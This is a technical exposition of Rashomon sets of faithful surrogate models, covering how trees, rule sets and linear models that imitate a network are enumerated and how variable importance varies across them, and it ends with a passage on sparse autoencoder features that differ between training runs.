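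Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the threshold, but it can miss a qualifying tree when the quick subtree for some group of rows is much worse than the best one. The table gives running times for trees of depth five, with $\lambda = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$. A dash means the algorithm did not finish within 90 hours and 200 GB of memory.

| Data set | Rows | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
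|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 0.09 s |
| Taxi tips | 1,224,158 | 27 | 13 s | 365 s | 1.2 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 s | 683 s | 0.8 s |
| Customer churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 h | 35 s |
| News sharing | 39,644 | 196 | – | 32 h | 10 min |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | 40 min |

SORTeD was slower than TreeFARMS on the taxi and diabetes data, while PRAXIS was the fastest on every data set. In Heile and colleagues' main comparison, which used 22 data sets, PRAXIS recovered at least 98.4% of the full set on average, and usually all of it. In a wider test with smaller penalties per leaf, the lowest average was 88.7%, on Monk2. The trees it missed mostly had scores close to the threshold. These omissions hardly matter to an analyst who wants a good alternative tree, but a single missing tree could be the exception to a claim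 about every faithful surrogate.

Even an exact algorithm can leave out relevant trees. Heile and colleagues found cases in which SORTeD returned fewer trees than an exact version of PRAXIS, which they attribute to how SORTeD handles duplicate columns. If "at least 16 years of education" and "income of at least 70,000" have the same answer in every row, SORTeD keeps one and drops the other. This is harmless when the goal is a single accurate tree, but someone who wants to know which explanations compete would miss every tree that uses the dropped question. If the teacher is a network, the analyst could add applicants for whom the two answers differ and get the network's predictions for them.

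### Rule sets

A rule set says yes if at least one of its rules applies, and no otherwise. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, list near-optimal rule sets with a similar search. Their score is the error plus a charge $\lambda$ for each rule. Adding a rule can turn a wrong "no" into a "yes", but it can never take back a wrong "yes". The lower bound for a partly built rule set $S$ is therefore

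$$b(S) = \text{false positives}(S) + \lambda\,|S|,$$

with false positives as a share of all rows. If $b(S)$ exceeds the threshold, the search can discard $S$ and everything that extends it.

The number of near-optimal explanations of the loan network depends on the model class. Trees of depth two gave two competing explanations. Among rule sets, two rules, "high income and steady job" and "large savings and guarantor", reproduce the network exactly. With the same $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$ as before, they form the only rule set on the list, because leaving out either rule lowers fidelity by at least 13 percentage points.

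The list covers only combinations of the candidate rules that the analyst supplies, which are usually conditions that hold for enough rows. There can still be too many combinations to list, so Ciaperoni and colleagues also estimate the number of near-optimal rule sets. They pick a random subset of the candidate rules and keep only the rule sets that contain, for example, an even number of them, which removes about half. After ten such filters, about one in 1,024 remains. If the search then finds 50 rule sets, the estimated total is 51,200. They repeat this and take the median, which is within a chosen factor of the true number with a chosen probability. The same method also gives nearly uniform random samples of the near-optimal rule sets. Their experiments covered Rashomon sets of up to $10^8$ rule sets.

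### Linear and additive models

A linear model's weights can vary continuously, so its Rashomon set is infinite and no algorithm can list it. A formula can describe it instead. Let $w^*$ be the weights with the lowest mean squared error, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of average products of the inputs. The set consists of all weights $w$ with

$$(w-w^*)^T\,\Sigma\,(w-w^*) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the extra squared error allowed. This is a filled ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two weights. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, use the corresponding result for ridge regression, where the set is also exactly an ellipsoid.

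For the teacher $x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.99, the ellipse is about 14 times as long as it is wide. It is narrow in the direction that changes the sum of the weights and long in the direction that raises one weight while lowering the other. This is why the sum of the weights varied so little in the earlier example while each separate weight varied so much.

For logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, an ellipsoid only approximates the Rashomon set. The loss is roughly quadratic near the best weights, so an analyst can replace $\Sigma$ with half the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, credit this approach to Dong and Rudin. Heile and colleagues mention a similar approximation for generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable. The approximation gets worse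 further from the centre, so an analyst should check the real loss of any model sampled from the ellipsoid.

Surrogates pose a particular problem when a linear rule can reproduce all the teacher's yes-or-no labels. Larger weights then always fit better, so without a penalty there are no best weights to put at the centre. Fitting the teacher's probabilities instead of its labels usually avoids this.

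### Sampling when no list is possible

For larger model classes, the remaining option is to sample near-optimal models. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, AISTATS 2026) presents a sampler that works with any kind of model and any loss. It is designed to find a small set of models that rely on different variables. On a synthetic problem and five real data sets, it covered a range of explanations comparable to or wider than that of exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models.

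In the 2024 version of the method, the sampler takes one trained model and transforms its inputs. Each transformation that keeps the loss low counts as another member of the set. Exploring neural networks this way takes little compute, but the new members are as hard to read as the original, so they are not surrogates in the sense used here.

That version also comes closest to using a teacher's labels. For tasks without true labels, Li and colleagues score other models against the original model's outputs, so the original model has zero loss by definition. Aïvodji and colleagues do the same for a fixed black box, but they search for the surrogates that look fairest rather than listing them all.

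One sampled surrogate that ignores income proves that a faithful surrogate can ignore income. But if all 10,000 sampled surrogates use income, one outside the sample might not. Only a complete list of near-optimal surrogates, or a formula like the ellipsoid, can rule that out.

### The Rashomon ratio and label noise

In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova and colleagues measure the size of the Rashomon set relative to the whole class. For a class with finitely many models, the Rashomon ratio is

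$$\frac{|\mathcal{R}(G,\varepsilon)|}{|G|}.$$

Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon ratio makes it more likely that a simple, accurate model exists, because there are more good models, any of which might be simple. To estimate the ratio, they sampled 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data, on 38 data sets. According to Heile and colleagues, even the large Rashomon sets in that work, with a tolerance of five percentage points, made up only about $10^{-37}$ percent of all the trees.

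The ratio does not measure how much the explanations disagree. With four features, there are 786 trees of depth up to two, and four of them are in the loan network's Rashomon set, a ratio of 0.5%. Raising the depth limit to four increases the number of possible trees to about 1.08 billion. The best trees then have seven leaves and match the network exactly, and the set contains 16 trees, all of which compute the same function. The set is four times as large and the ratio has fallen to about 0.0000015%, but the number of competing explanations has dropped from two to one.

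Semenova, Chen and colleagues identified noisy labels as one reason Rashomon sets are often large for real data. They randomly flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets and used TreeFARMS to recount the near-optimal trees of depth four, repeating this 25 times at each noise level. On average, both the number of trees and the number of distinct patterns of predictions increased with the noise. On most of the data sets, the patterns also differed more from one another. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

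A short calculation shows one reason for the growth. If a model has error $L$ and each label flips with probability $\rho$, its expected error becomes

$$\rho + (1-2\rho)L.$$

All differences between models therefore shrink to $1-2\rho$ times their original size. With 25% of the labels flipped, a model that was four percentage points worse than the best is only two points worse, and may now fall within the tolerance.

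### When the labels come from a network

A trained network's labels have no such noise, so the Rashomon set of surrogates may be smaller than that of models fitted to real outcomes. This is an inference from results on noisy labels, and no study seems to have tested it.

Suppose real repayment records matched the loan network's decisions except that a random 25% were flipped. The income tree would then score about 0.347 and the savings tree about 0.348, a difference of 0.3%. With the network's labels, the difference is 1.2%. A tolerance of 1% would therefore admit both trees when they are scored against the records, but only the income tree when they are scored against the network's labels.

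Noise-free labels help much less if the surrogates are too simple. Semenova, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on diversity, which they define as the average share of inputs on which two patterns of predictions in the set differ. If the best model has error $L$ and the tolerance is $\varepsilon$ (here an amount added to the error), diversity is at most

$$2(L+\varepsilon)(1-L-\varepsilon) + 2\varepsilon.$$

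With a tolerance of 0.02, the limit is 0.08 for a class that contains an exact surrogate. For depth-two trees of the loan network, where $L = 0.134$, the limit is 0.30. The formula treats errors caused by noise the same as errors caused by a tree being too small. A shallow tree that imitates a large network may well have as high an error as a good model of noisy data, and the theorem then allows as much disagreement.

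Converting numbers to yes-or-no features can also bring back something that looks like noise. Suppose a network approves incomes above 50,000, but the only feature is whether income exceeds 40,000. Applicants with incomes of 45,000 and 60,000 have identical rows but different labels, so the tree has to get one group wrong, however often the analyst queries the network. The bound for identical rows in TreeFARMS measures this unavoidable error, so an analyst could use it to decide whether to add another cut-off.

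Unlimited queries do remove the problem of small samples, and the Higgs result suggests that PRAXIS can handle millions of labelled inputs. Queries cannot decide which inputs should count, though. Xin and colleagues prove that if someone deletes a share $s$ of the rows, the best tree for the remaining rows is already on the original list, provided that

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{2s}{\text{Obj}(t^*)},$$

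where $t^*$ is the best tree for all the rows. For the depth-two loan trees, deleting 1% of applicants requires a tolerance of about 12%. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, likewise report that a Rashomon set remains valid under small shifts in the data. Neither result covers a switch from realistic applicants to artificial ones whose features are independent.

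### How the settings shape the list

A list is complete only for the features, depth, leaf penalty and tolerance that the analyst chose. TreeFARMS, SORTeD, PRAXIS and the rule-set algorithms all require yes-or-no features, so numerical variables must first be split at cut-offs. Including every possible cut-off could turn each numerical variable into as many features as there are rows. Heile and colleagues mostly used cut-offs suggested by a preliminary collection of small trees, so that collection affects which surrogates can appear.

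Depth is also a limit, and most of the experiments stop at five questions per path. Heile and colleagues report that PRAXIS finished a run at depth seven in 11 seconds, while SORTeD had not finished after 150 hours. But a tree of that depth can have 128 leaves, which is a lot to read.

The effect of the tolerance $\varepsilon$ depends on the leaf charge $\lambda$. For the depth-two loan trees with $\lambda = 0.01$, lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.02 to 0.01 removes the savings tree from the list, so income and job appear to be the only good explanation. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.05 brings the savings tree back, although neither tree's fidelity has changed, because $\varepsilon$ is a proportion of the whole score. A higher leaf charge raises both trees' scores equally, so the gap between them becomes a smaller proportion of the score.

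An analyst who wants all trees with an error of at most $e$ can set the threshold to $e + \lambda 2^d$, where $\lambda$ is the leaf penalty and $d$ is the maximum depth, and then remove the trees with larger errors. This finds every such tree because no tree of that depth has more than $2^d$ leaves. At depth two and $\lambda = 0.01$, this adds only 0.04 to the threshold. At depth five it adds 0.32, which would usually admit far too many trees to list, so the analyst would need a much smaller leaf penalty.

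## Measuring how far explanations vary across the set

A list of near-optimal surrogates can contain millions of trees, too many to read one by one. Researchers therefore summarise the set, usually by calculating how much each surrogate relies on a variable and reporting how that number varies across the set.

### The reliance of a single surrogate

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure reliance by scrambling a variable. To find how much a surrogate $g$ relies on $x_1$, one replaces the value of $x_1$ in each input with the value from another, randomly chosen input, and leaves everything else alone. This keeps the overall spread of $x_1$ but destroys its connection with the output. With the teacher $h$ in place of the true outcomes, the losses before and after scrambling are

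$$e_{\text{orig}}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(g(x_1,x_2),h(x_1,x_2))\big], \qquad e_{\text{switch}}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(g(x_1',x_2),h(x_1,x_2))\big],$$

where $x_1'$ comes from the other input. Fisher and colleagues mainly use the ratio of the two, which is 1 for a surrogate that doesn't rely on $x_1$ and 2 for one whose loss doubles. They also give a version that uses the difference,

$$MR(g) = e_{\text{switch}}(g) - e_{\text{orig}}(g),$$

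for which no reliance is 0. The difference suits surrogates better. An exact surrogate has no original loss, so its ratio is undefined, and a nearly exact one has an enormous ratio. When the teacher is $x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.99, scrambling $x_1$ raises the error of the surrogate $2x_1$ from 0.02 to 7.98. The ratio is 399, mostly because the original error was so small.

### The range over the set

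Model class reliance is the smallest and largest reliance of any model in the Rashomon set:

$$MCR_-(\varepsilon) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{R}_h(G,\varepsilon)} MR(g), \qquad MCR_+(\varepsilon) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{R}_h(G,\varepsilon)} MR(g).$$

If the range of a variable's importance across the set is narrow, the choice of surrogate barely affects the importance an analyst reports. A narrow range well above zero means that every faithful surrogate relies on the variable, and a narrow range near zero means that an analyst can drop it with little loss of fidelity. If the range is wide, two analysts with equally faithful surrogates could report very different importance for the same variable. If a wide range reaches zero, at least one faithful surrogate does not rely on the variable.

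A property's range can reach zero even when the network uses that property. The list for the loan network had four trees, two that use income and a steady job and two that use savings and a guarantor. Scrambling income raises an income tree's disagreement with the network from 13.4% to 29.7% of applicants but makes no difference to a savings tree, so the range for income is 0 to 0.16. The other three properties have almost the same range. Yet scrambling any one of the four changes the network's decision for about 16% of applicants, so the network's own value is at the top of every range.

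Separate ranges also hide the trade-offs between variables. From the four ranges alone, a reader could think that some faithful tree ignores all four properties. A variable importance cloud avoids this by keeping each model's reliances on all the variables together. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* credits the idea to Dong and Rudin. The cloud for the loan trees has only two clusters, one of trees that rely on income and job and one of trees that rely on savings and guarantor.

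The spread also depends on which kinds of model the analyst allows into the set. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares clouds for sets that mix several kinds of model with clouds for sets of decision trees alone. On one task, the models in the mixed set agreed about importance, while the trees-only set included models with negative importance scores for some variables. A neural network can apparently solve that task perfectly, and only the mixed set includes neural networks. A larger class can narrow the range because better models raise the standard that the others have to meet. This approach is limited for surrogates, because a class that includes neural networks is no longer readable.

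### Ranges for two correlated inputs

For the teacher $x_1 + x_2$, one can calculate the ranges by hand. Take a surrogate $ax_1 + bx_2$, and let $s$ be the amount by which its average weight differs from 1 and $d$ half the difference between its weights, so that $a = 1 + s + d$ and $b = 1 + s - d$. Its squared error is then

$$3.98\,s^2 + 0.02\,d^2.$$

Changing both weights together raises the error 199 times as much as moving the same amount of weight from one to the other. With a tolerance of 0.02, which admits surrogates with an $R^2$ of at least 0.995, the amount moved between the weights, $d$, can be as large as 1, but the change they share, $s$, can only be about 0.07. Each weight can therefore range from about 0 to 2, while their sum stays between about 1.86 and 2.14.

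The same calculation works with more variables. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give the exact range of any weighted sum $c^Tw$ of a linear model's weights:

$$c^T w^* \pm \sqrt{\varepsilon\; c^T \Sigma^{-1} c}.$$

The symbols mean the same as in the ellipsoid formula for linear models. In the example, $c^T\Sigma^{-1}c$ is about 50 for a single weight and about 1 for the sum.

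The range for reliance is even wider than the range for the weights. A formula from Fisher and colleagues gives the reliance on $x_1$ as $2a(1.99 - 0.99b)$, which is 2 for the teacher, 0 for the surrogate $2x_2$ and 7.96 for the surrogate $2x_1$. The two surrogates' values are practically the ends of the range. The midpoint would be a poor estimate of the teacher's reliance because it is almost twice as large.

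Scrambling both inputs together gives a more informative answer. Fisher and colleagues' definition allows this because $x_1$ can stand for a group of variables. Reliance on the pair is $3.98(a+b)$, which ranges only from about 7.4 to 8.5 across the set.

The other change is to scramble $x_1$ only among inputs that have the same $x_2$. This conditional reliance measures how much a surrogate uses information that is in $x_1$ but not in $x_2$. In the example it equals about $0.04a$, so it ranges from 0 to 0.08 across the faithful surrogates, at most 2% of the output variance. Conditional scrambling also avoids unrealistic combinations, such as a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$. However, exact matches are rare when the variables are continuous. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting $x_1$ from the other variables and scrambling only the prediction errors, which is valid if the size and spread of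 those errors do not depend on the other variables.

### When the model class is wrong

If the teacher is not linear, the range of reliance across linear surrogates may not include the teacher's own reliance. Fisher and colleagues tested a version of this problem with simulated outcomes. The true function was $x_1 + 2x_2 - \gamma(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, and they fitted linear models as they increased $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.5. They checked how often a 95% interval for model class reliance contained the true function's reliance. It did so at the intended rate up to $\gamma = 0.3$, where a standard interval from refitting one model was starting to fail. From $\gamma = 0.4$, both were unreliable. The model class reliance intervals were more robust because they were two to four times as wide.

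Larger samples generally made the errors worse, because the intervals became narrower around the wrong value. Querying a network more often would have the same effect if the surrogates were too simple.

Fisher and colleagues also applied the method to a real black box, COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a secret formula to score defendants' risk of reoffending. They fitted flexible models to the published scores and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the main factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one well-fitting model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. The loan trees satisfy that assumption for each of the four properties separately, but no single tree matches the network on all four.

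### Rankings that every good model supports

Laberge and colleagues keep only the statements on which the whole Rashomon set agrees. They work with attributions, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the input variables. Their method has two rules:

1. Keep a variable only if its attribution has the same sign in every good model.
2. Rank one variable above another only if its attribution is at least as large in every good model, ignoring the sign.

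If two good models rank a pair of features differently, the method leaves that pair unranked. The result is a partial order, which a diagram can show with an arrow for each comparison on which the good models all agree. In the example of $x_1 + x_2$, at an input where both are 1, the attributions are the weights $a$ and $b$. The method would leave $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked at any tolerance above zero.

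Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on a function that treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ identically, depends less on $x_3$ and ignores $x_4$. All five predicted well. At a point where $x_1$ and $x_2$ were equal, the average attributions were 4.65 for $x_2$, 3.90 for $x_1$, 2.23 for $x_3$ and −0.15 for $x_4$. Averaging the ranks also put $x_2$ above $x_1$, although their roles in the function are the same. One network, with the second-lowest error of the five, had ranked $x_1$ higher. The partial order instead leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked, puts both above $x_3$, and drops $x_4$ because the networks disagreed about its sign.

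Laberge and colleagues then applied the method to larger problems. For house prices, they used additive models with 15 variables and allowed $200 more error than the best model. The cheapest house cost $52,000, and the good models' predictions for it ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. A small tolerance in average error can therefore allow predictions for an unusual input to differ widely. In the best model, the lack of a garage lowered the predicted price, but in others it did not, so the partial order omitted it. For a house that sold for $466,000, overall quality ranked first in every good model. The researchers had already removed one variable from each strongly correlated pair, so this was an easier test than most real data.

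Their COMPAS example is closer to the problem of surrogates. They fitted models to the COMPAS scores and compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, who scored 6, with a 54-year-old white man with three priors, who scored 3. The best model attributed part of the gap to race. Among models with a loss up to 2% higher, some gave race the opposite sign, but all ranked age first. These surrogates used seven variables, while COMPAS uses 137 factors. Their typical error was about 2.1 points on a ten-point scale, nearly as large as the 2.4-point gap the surrogates predicted between the two men, so even agreement among all of them is fairly weak evidence about COMPAS.

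In the third example, which predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, the good models were all the random forests built from at least 798 of the same 1,000 trees. For one woman with a low predicted income, every forest gave gender an attribution close to zero. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models relied on gender. I think this is too strong, because any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, which makes agreement more likely, and the forests cover only part of the full Rashomon set. The models also use marital status and family relationship, which can carry information about gender.

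Laberge and colleagues require complete agreement, even if 999 models give one result and a single model gives the opposite, because that model is still a good one by the analyst's own standard. Majority voting can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three models rank three variables as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority order is circular.

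### Resampling the data as well

A Rashomon set can change greatly when the data change slightly. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues drew 500 samples with replacement from a benchmark data set of 124 rows. Across these samples, the number of near-optimal trees ranged from ten to more than 10,000. Reliance on one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, so some near-optimal trees did not rely on it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where all of them did. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes this as a reproducibility problem, because changing even one observation can alter an importance estimate.

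The Rashomon importance distribution combines both kinds of variation. For each resampled data set $D$, one finds the Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}(D)$ and the share of its models whose reliance on variable $j$ is at most $k$. The distribution is the average of these shares:

$$\text{RID}_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\frac{|\{g \in \mathcal{R}(D) : MR_j(g) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}(D)|}\right].$$

Every resample counts equally, no matter how many models its set contains. At any given $k$, 738 resamples are enough to estimate the share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

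Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems where they knew the true function. It separated relevant from irrelevant variables perfectly, as did four of the other methods, including the variable importance cloud. It was better than the other methods at estimating how much the true function relies on each variable. Its intervals, from a single training set, contained the true function's reliance on new data 95% of the time, while each competing method almost always missed the value for at least one variable. Its intervals were also more stable across 50 independent data sets. On the problems with noise, their median overlap was 0.69 (1 is perfect overlap), compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and the cloud.

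Donnelly and colleagues then searched for genes linked to high levels of HIV in 14,614 infected cells. The gene LINC00486 came first, with a 78.4% probability of positive reliance, which they present as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models. I think it shows that most good trees use the gene. The range from model class reliance included zero in 96.2% of the resamples, so nearly every resample also has a good tree that does without it. The gene is therefore not necessary for accurate prediction, though it is still a sensible candidate for a laboratory experiment.

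Resampling should matter less for surrogates, because a network's labels are free of noise and an analyst can always query it for more.

### Averaging or agreement

Laberge and colleagues prove that their partial order never contradicts a ranking based on average attributions or average ranks, provided that the averages are taken only over models in the Rashomon set. Averaging also ranks pairs of features that the partial order leaves unranked, and these extra rankings may or may not be right, depending on the case.

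For the loan trees, averaging is more informative than requiring agreement, which leaves nothing to report because no property matters in all four trees. The average reliance on each property is about 0.08, so all four correctly appear to matter about equally. But this average is only half of the network's reliance. In the two-input example, the average weights across the ellipse are exactly the teacher's, 1 and 1. But the average reliance on $x_1$ is about 2.5 instead of 2, because reliance grows roughly with the square of the weight.

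An average also depends on how one counts models, because a function with many predictively equivalent trees gets more weight than a function with few. Duplicates do not affect a minimum, a maximum or a requirement of complete agreement. But a single unusual model can determine any of these, while it barely changes an average over thousands.

### Attributions across equally good networks

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) measures how much attributions vary between neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The study varies the network rather than the surrogate, so each attribution may be correct for its own network.

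Müller and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three tables of numbers and 20 on news articles, showing each network the same examples in the same order. They kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy, and these had nearly indistinguishable outputs. They then compared the networks' explanations using five attribution methods, including LIME, and found large differences in most cases, particularly in which variables were most important.

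How much the explanations appeared to vary depended heavily on the measure. Some comparisons used the overlap between two lists of top variables, and others used the distance between the attribution scores. On tabular data, methods based on the network's gradients often gave small distances but large disagreements about the top variables. This can happen when several variables have similar scores, because a tiny change can then reorder them. An analyst who reports only one measure could therefore make the same explanations look either stable or unstable.

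Müller and colleagues also checked that the variation did not come from the attribution methods' random sampling. Some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples or steps as others before their attributions settled. For LIME and a similar method, the default settings in a popular software package were too low for many of the networks. With those defaults, some sampling error would have looked like a difference between networks.

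### How the tolerance changes the answer

The ranges for a linear surrogate grow with the square root of the tolerance, so a hundred times the tolerance gives ranges ten times as wide. For the teacher $x_1 + x_2$, they are:

| Error tolerance | Lowest $R^2$ admitted | Range of each weight | Range of the sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0002 | 0.99995 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 1.99 to 2.01 |
| 0.002 | 0.9995 | 0.68 to 1.32 | 1.96 to 2.04 |
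| 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.00 to 2.00 | 1.86 to 2.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | −2.17 to 4.17 | 1.55 to 2.45 |

Some conclusions hold at much larger tolerances than others. The surrogates differ in which weight is larger at any tolerance above zero. Each weight is positive in every surrogate until the tolerance reaches about 0.02, and the sum of the weights is positive in every surrogate until the tolerance is large enough to admit one with an $R^2$ of zero. Reporting the tolerance at which each conclusion fails is therefore more useful than reporting all the conclusions at one arbitrary tolerance.

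Laberge and colleagues use a similar idea to choose a tolerance. They count how many possible statements about signs and rankings still have complete agreement, and plot this number against the tolerance. The number can only fall as the tolerance rises. They look for an "elbow" after which it falls more slowly, so that a slightly larger tolerance would not overturn many conclusions. They acknowledge that nobody has a good general rule for choosing the tolerance.

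Sampling error sets a minimum for the tolerance. Fisher and colleagues show how much to enlarge the tolerance so that the range for a property of the model, such as a weight, includes the best model's value with a chosen probability. For yes-or-no outputs and 95% confidence, their formula gives an enlargement of about 0.086 with 1,000 inputs and 0.003 with a million. Unlimited queries to a network can therefore make this part of the tolerance negligible. Any further tolerance reflects a judgement about how much fidelity matters.

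Other researchers fix the number of models instead. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) summarises the best 1,000 sparse logistic models for a synthetic problem with correlated inputs, showing the minimum, maximum and average reliance for each variable. Arslan and colleagues tested how many trees such a summary needs. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, to compare importance rankings from the best tree and the best 100 trees with rankings from 10,000 trees. On a bank data set, $\tau$ was −0.22 for the best tree and 0.64 for the best 100. The best 100 trees also gave the same top five variables as the 10,000, so a fairly small set can be enough for a rough ranking. A small set is less suitable for finding the extremes, because one tree outside the best 100 could widen a range.

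A smaller tolerance does not necessarily bring the ranges closer to the truth. Donnelly and colleagues prove that it does for linear models if the true function is linear and there is enough data. It may not when the surrogates are too simple, as in the loan network example. Once the tolerance is low enough to exclude the savings trees, the range for savings shrinks from 0–0.16 to 0, even though the network's reliance on savings is still 0.16.

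## Sparse autoencoders that differ between training runs

The surrogates described so far imitate a network's outputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead rebuilds the network's activations, the numbers inside it, from a long list of features that people can try to interpret. SAEs have millions of weights, so researchers can't list every near-optimal SAE the way TreeFARMS lists near-optimal trees. They can only sample them, usually by training an SAE several times from different random starting weights. Runs that rebuild the activations about equally well often produce different features.

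### How an SAE stands in for activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers at every layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, the list has 768 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. An SAE takes the whole list $h$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

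The encoder produces $z$, which has one coefficient for each feature. There may be 16,384 features, but the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all the coefficients to zero. Each feature has a direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder adds up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it.

Training minimises

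$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha\, S(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $S$ penalises active features. In the older design, $S$ is the sum of the coefficients (an L1 penalty) and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and discards the rest. The usual measure of fidelity is explained variance, which is $R^2$ applied to activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a value of 0.89 for a TopK SAE with 16,384 features that describes each GPT-2 token with 64 of them.

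### Why one objective allows several feature lists

A sparse autoencoder's training objective does not depend on what the features mean or how later layers use them. Reordering the features does not change the loss, but that is only a difference in notation. Real ambiguity can arise when a concept does not lie along a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) discusses language models that arrange the days of the week around a circle. Several sets of features can cover such a shape, so different runs can give different but equally valid descriptions.

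For example, suppose the activations cover a circle evenly, and an SAE has three features for it, at most two of them active at once. Directions at 0°, 120° and 240° can reconstruct every point exactly, because each point lies between two of them. Directions at 60°, 180° and 300° can do the same. A real encoder would only approximate the right coefficients, but by symmetry it would do equally well in both cases. If the circle represents the days of the week, with Monday at 0°, one run's features would correspond roughly to Monday, Wednesday and Saturday, and the other's to Tuesday, the boundary between Thursday and Friday, and Sunday.

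Two runs can learn the same directions but activate different features on the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some sets of directions, any encoder has an alternative that is just as accurate but activates different features on some inputs. For example, with directions at 0°, 45° and 90°, an SAE can build a unit vector at 30° from the first and third directions, with coefficients that add up to 1.37, or from the first and second, with coefficients that add up to 1.07. Both options give a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ the same reconstruction loss, whereas an L1 penalty favours the smaller total.

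Sparsity can also help make the learned features unique. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem under which two runs must find the same features, apart from their order and scale. The theorem requires perfect reconstruction with at most $k$ active features, enough varied examples, and feature directions for which no two different sets of $k$ coefficients give the same result. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) calls such assumptions strong, and they are very far from practice. The theorem uses $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ examples for $F$ features, which is about $10^{363}$ for the GPT-2 SAE above. That SAE also leaves 11% of the variance unexplained. The theorem therefore makes agreement between runs plausible but does not guarantee it.

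### Matching the features of two runs

Feature 12 in one run has no connection with feature 12 in another, so researchers have to match features before comparing them. They measure the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs each feature in one run with exactly one in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. A simpler method matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run, even if several features share that neighbour. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods identify nearly the same matches.

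Researchers usually count a feature as shared between two runs if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from the other run. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. But two matched features can still differ considerably, because a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, at which one direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

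### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same feature in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Two runs shared 42% of their features for an SAE with about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B.

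The similarities clustered into close matches and poor ones, so features falling just short of the threshold don't fully explain the low figures. The unmatched features were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given this description could predict fairly well when the feature would activate. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to something quite different. A single run therefore misses features that researchers would consider meaningful.

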